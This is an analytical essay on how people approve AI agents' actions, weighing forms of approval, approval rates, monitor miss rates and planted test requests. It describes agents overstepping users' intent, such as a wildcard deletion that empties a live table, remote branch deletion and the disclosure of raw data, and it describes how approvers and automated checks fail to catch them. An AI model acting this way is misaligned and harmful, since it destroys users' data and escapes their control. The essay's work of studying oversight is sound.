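Suppose a company keeps former customers' records in a table called `customers_archive` and current customers' records in `customers_live`. An employee tells an agent to delete the old records. The agent proposes the command `purge customers*` (invented for this example), with the summary "Delete old customer records". The asterisk makes the command apply to every table whose name begins with "customers", so it would empty the live table too.

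Agents do make mistakes like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's programming agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

The table shows what the employee might enter under each form of approval, assuming that she can see both the summary and the command.

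| Form of approval | What she enters | What could alert her to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking | Nothing | Reading the command, if she chooses to |
| Typing "yes" | "yes" | Reading the command, if she chooses to |
| Verbatim restatement | `purge customers*` | Having to type the asterisk |
| Restatement from memory | "Delete the old customer records" | Finding that she can't say which tables the command covers |
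| Stating the expected effect | "The archive loses about 40,000 records and nothing else changes" | A count showing that 52,000 records would go, from two tables |

Typing "yes" is hardly better than clicking. It takes a little longer, but she types the same word whatever the request is.

The value of verbatim restatement depends on what she copies. If she copies the summary, she types four words that match what she wanted. Copying the command may make her wonder what the asterisk is for, but she has to know enough about commands to work it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage people's files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the file contains. Even an expert can't learn what that code does by copying the command.

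Restating the command from memory could show her that she hasn't taken it in. But she is likely to remember the gist, "delete the old customer records", which she could say without reading the command because that is what she asked for. A listener would think she had understood the request. When the error is a single character, restating from memory may well expose it less often than copying the command, even though restating takes more thought.

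Stating the expected effect makes her think about the records rather than the words, but her answer only describes what she wants to happen. To find the error, she must carefully work out what the command does or compare her answer with a dry run, which counts the records the command would delete without deleting them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar exercise, though it is untested. Before seeing the answers, reviewers would predict which resources an action affects, say how to undo it, and find the evidence for the agent's claims.

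Some indirect evidence supports making the prediction first. Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, had students search screens of 160 Japanese characters for four particular ones. The researchers analysed results from 183 students, some of whom searched the same screens twice. These students missed fewer characters if their earlier marks were hidden during the second search. If the marks were visible, they finished the second search faster, presumably because they trusted the first. An approver who has already read "Delete old customer records" may similarly look less carefully at the command. But searching for characters is much simpler than predicting a command's effects, so the benefit may not carry over.

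Software could also block the command if the dry run went beyond what the employee had said. This would work even if she weren't paying attention when the request arrived, because her statement would limit the agent rather than focus her attention. She could set that limit once, at the start of the job, instead of restating every action.

### When the summary leaves out the live table

None of the five forms can reliably expose the error if the employee sees only the summary. Whether she copies the summary or remembers it correctly, she will leave out the live table too, and the effect she expects will also match the summary. She is like a driver who can't see the signal and calls out the colour a colleague reported. At best, having to state the effect might lead her to ask which tables the command covers.

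Anthropic's engineers designed an automated check on their agent's actions that reads only the user's messages and the actions themselves. They removed the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive one couldn't lead the check to a bad decision. In their tests, the check did worse when they included the explanations and the results of earlier actions.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. An approver who understands the command can spot the error in `purge customers*`, but she still has to work out its effect herself.

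### How often people approve agents' requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the actions it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who judged every action correctly would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless.

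The same Anthropic article describes a more informative experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall from 17% to 5% may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even 17% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

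Users are much more critical of plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to understand than a command and comes when they still want to influence the work. A rejection may also just be a request for a change.

Someone could easily adapt this experiment to test restatement. One group would click to approve, and four others would each use one of the other forms of approval. With about 185 people in each group, or 925 in total, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6% with clicking to 25% with any one of the other forms. Anthropic hired more people than that. The researchers should also count how many harmless requests people refused, since a tedious form of approval might make them refuse more requests of every kind.

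People can miss errors even when they are more involved in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. They readily noticed faults that made the code visibly fail, but often missed those that didn't, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A participant could have accurately described the agent's work, including that the tests had passed, without knowing that the code was wrong.

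### Making people think before they see the AI's advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to stop people from accepting an AI's advice too readily. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise that ingredient. In some conditions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to choose their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

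When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. When people first had to decide for themselves, wait or click a button, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without AI help chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. Deciding first was not reliably better than waiting or clicking a button, so the results don't show that people need to commit to an answer.

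The obstacles did not improve accuracy overall. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without. By a rough calculation, their accuracy rose 19 percentage points on questions where the AI was wrong but fell about five on those where it was right. If the AI had been wrong only once in a hundred questions, the same changes would have made people less accurate overall. An obstacle might still be worthwhile for an approver, because refusing a harmless deletion is much less serious than losing the live table.

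Participants could also see a photograph of the meal, so they could notice if the AI had overlooked the rice. An approver who sees only the agent's summary has no comparable evidence to check it against, so making her decide first may help her less.

Later studies of such obstacles, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three obstacles failed to reduce the bias the advice introduced.

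In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an agent's request. They had 214 people review AI-written plans, and drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

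People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed reliably from those who just clicked. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to judge a check by how helpful people find it.

The study's main statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In the model, looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with just clicking. But the model also reverses the raw ranking of all four groups, and it shows people as more accurate on the faulty plans, when they were actually less accurate. This may be because the researchers accidentally set the model to predict wrong answers, in which case looking for assumptions helped. Somebody would need to check the data before relying on either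 conclusion.

### Comparing a request with the facts

Hossain and colleagues tested what people need to see when they approve an agent's requests. They split 80 volunteers into groups that used different approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What approvers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
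|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence, for example that the file going to the auditor contained raw invoice data, reduced unsafe approvals by another eight points, but this could be due to chance. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the consequence was stated.

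These estimates are rough because only 20 people used each screen. The volunteers also had far more reason to be suspicious than a real approver, since half their requests were unsafe. But unsafe approvals still fell by a large amount, even though nobody had to restate anything. A company with a limited budget should probably show approvers the restriction and the relevant history before it makes them type anything.

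*From Review to Reuse* (2026) provides similar evidence from people assessing work that an agent had already finished. In one task, the agent had read a list of existing reviews but failed to use it to filter out old reviews before updating a spreadsheet. One in ten of the participants who looked only at the agent's final output assessed the work correctly, while 17 of 23 did so after comparing different sources, for example by checking the output against the original instructions. Participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may simply have been more careful. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have noticed the old reviews without knowing which reviews should have been there.

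### The cost of restating everything

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests and takes 20 seconds to read and restate each one. Restating them all would take 5.6 hours, while restating 50 selected requests would take 17 minutes.

The saving is worthwhile only if the selection includes the dangerous requests. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 are dangerous and that she catches half of the dangerous ones she restates. If she restates everything, she catches five. If she restates 50 that include nine of the dangerous ones, she catches four or five in a twentieth of the time. If somebody picks the 50 at random, she catches about one dangerous request for every 4,000 requests of all kinds.

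*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also concludes that reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones. It uses a simulation in which approvers become more likely to accept a request with each one they see. The rate at which they tired was an assumption, and changing it changed which selection method worked best.

Good selection also raises the share of dangerous requests, in this example from one in 100 to nearly one in five, so the approver has more reason to expect one. This should help because people miss targets more often when they are rare.

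A company could start by selecting actions that are hard to undo, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. That would include the deletion of the live table and the request to send report.csv, since the disclosure can't be reversed once the auditor has seen the data. It wouldn't include the earlier step in which the agent copied the data into the file.

An automated check could also do the selecting. In the one Anthropic built, a fast filter flags possible problems, then a slower stage decides whether to block them. In one test, the filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and in another it missed about 7% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarms to 0.4%, but the system then missed 17% of those 52. If a person reviewed everything the filter flagged instead, she would get about 85 harmless requests for every 1,000 ordinary actions,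 plus any dangerous ones it found. At 20 seconds each, the harmless ones would take her about 28 minutes.

Restating the action might be a good use of the user's time. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The user should know better than a machine what she agreed to, though nobody has tested whether restating the action would help her decide.

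Ordinary approval would not make up for a poor choice of which actions to restate. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those.

People may also switch off a check that takes too long. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already begin in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. Restatement could not have helped in those cases unless the software had required it, and some of those users might then have chosen different software.

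### Copying, stock phrases and help from another AI

An approver who has to type a restatement can paste in the agent's own words. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used an AI that sometimes gave plausible but false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied and pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Copying may have been a sign of their carelessness rather than its cause, so blocking it might not make them more careful. Software can prevent pasting or hide the text, but people can still retype a sentence without thinking.

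Asking people to restate the action from memory makes copying harder but encourages stock phrases such as "Make the changes I asked for," which describes almost any request. To prevent this, software could ask a different question each time, such as which tables will change, who will receive the file, or whether the action can be undone. But an employee who correctly answers that a deletion can't be undone may not have noticed that it includes the live table. The software also needs a correct answer to compare against, and it can't get that from the agent's summary if the summary might be wrong.

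She could have another AI write the restatement. The result would probably be fluent and might be more accurate than her own, but she wouldn't have to read it. If the second AI worked only from the agent's summary, it would leave out the live table too. If it could read the command and the list of tables, it might well find the error. In that case, the company should run it as a separate check rather than have the approver pass off its work as her own. She would still have to decide what to do when it reported a problem.

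It is hard to stop people from using an AI in this way. A company could make approvers answer aloud or within a few seconds, but a short time limit would encourage the haste that the check is supposed to prevent.

Planted test requests avoid some of these difficulties, because they measure whether an approver refuses dangerous actions rather than how well she describes them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses the general approach of measuring the quality of human oversight. A company could plant tests as Anthropic did, by changing the text of a request so that approving it does no harm. Approvers who expect tests may also read every request more carefully, as students concentrate better on a lecture when they expect questions.

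However, a few tests reveal little about any one person. If a company plants five dangerous-looking test requests among 1,000, an approver who catches only half of all dangerous requests has nearly a one-in-five chance of catching at least four. More frequent tests would give a better estimate, but they would waste more time, and the approver might start to assume that anything alarming was a test.

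The tests also have to resemble the errors that agents make. It is easy to plant a command that would obviously wipe a disk, and much harder to plant one that looks harmless unless the approver knows what happened six steps earlier. Someone could refuse every planted command and still miss a real error, such as sending report.csv to the auditor.
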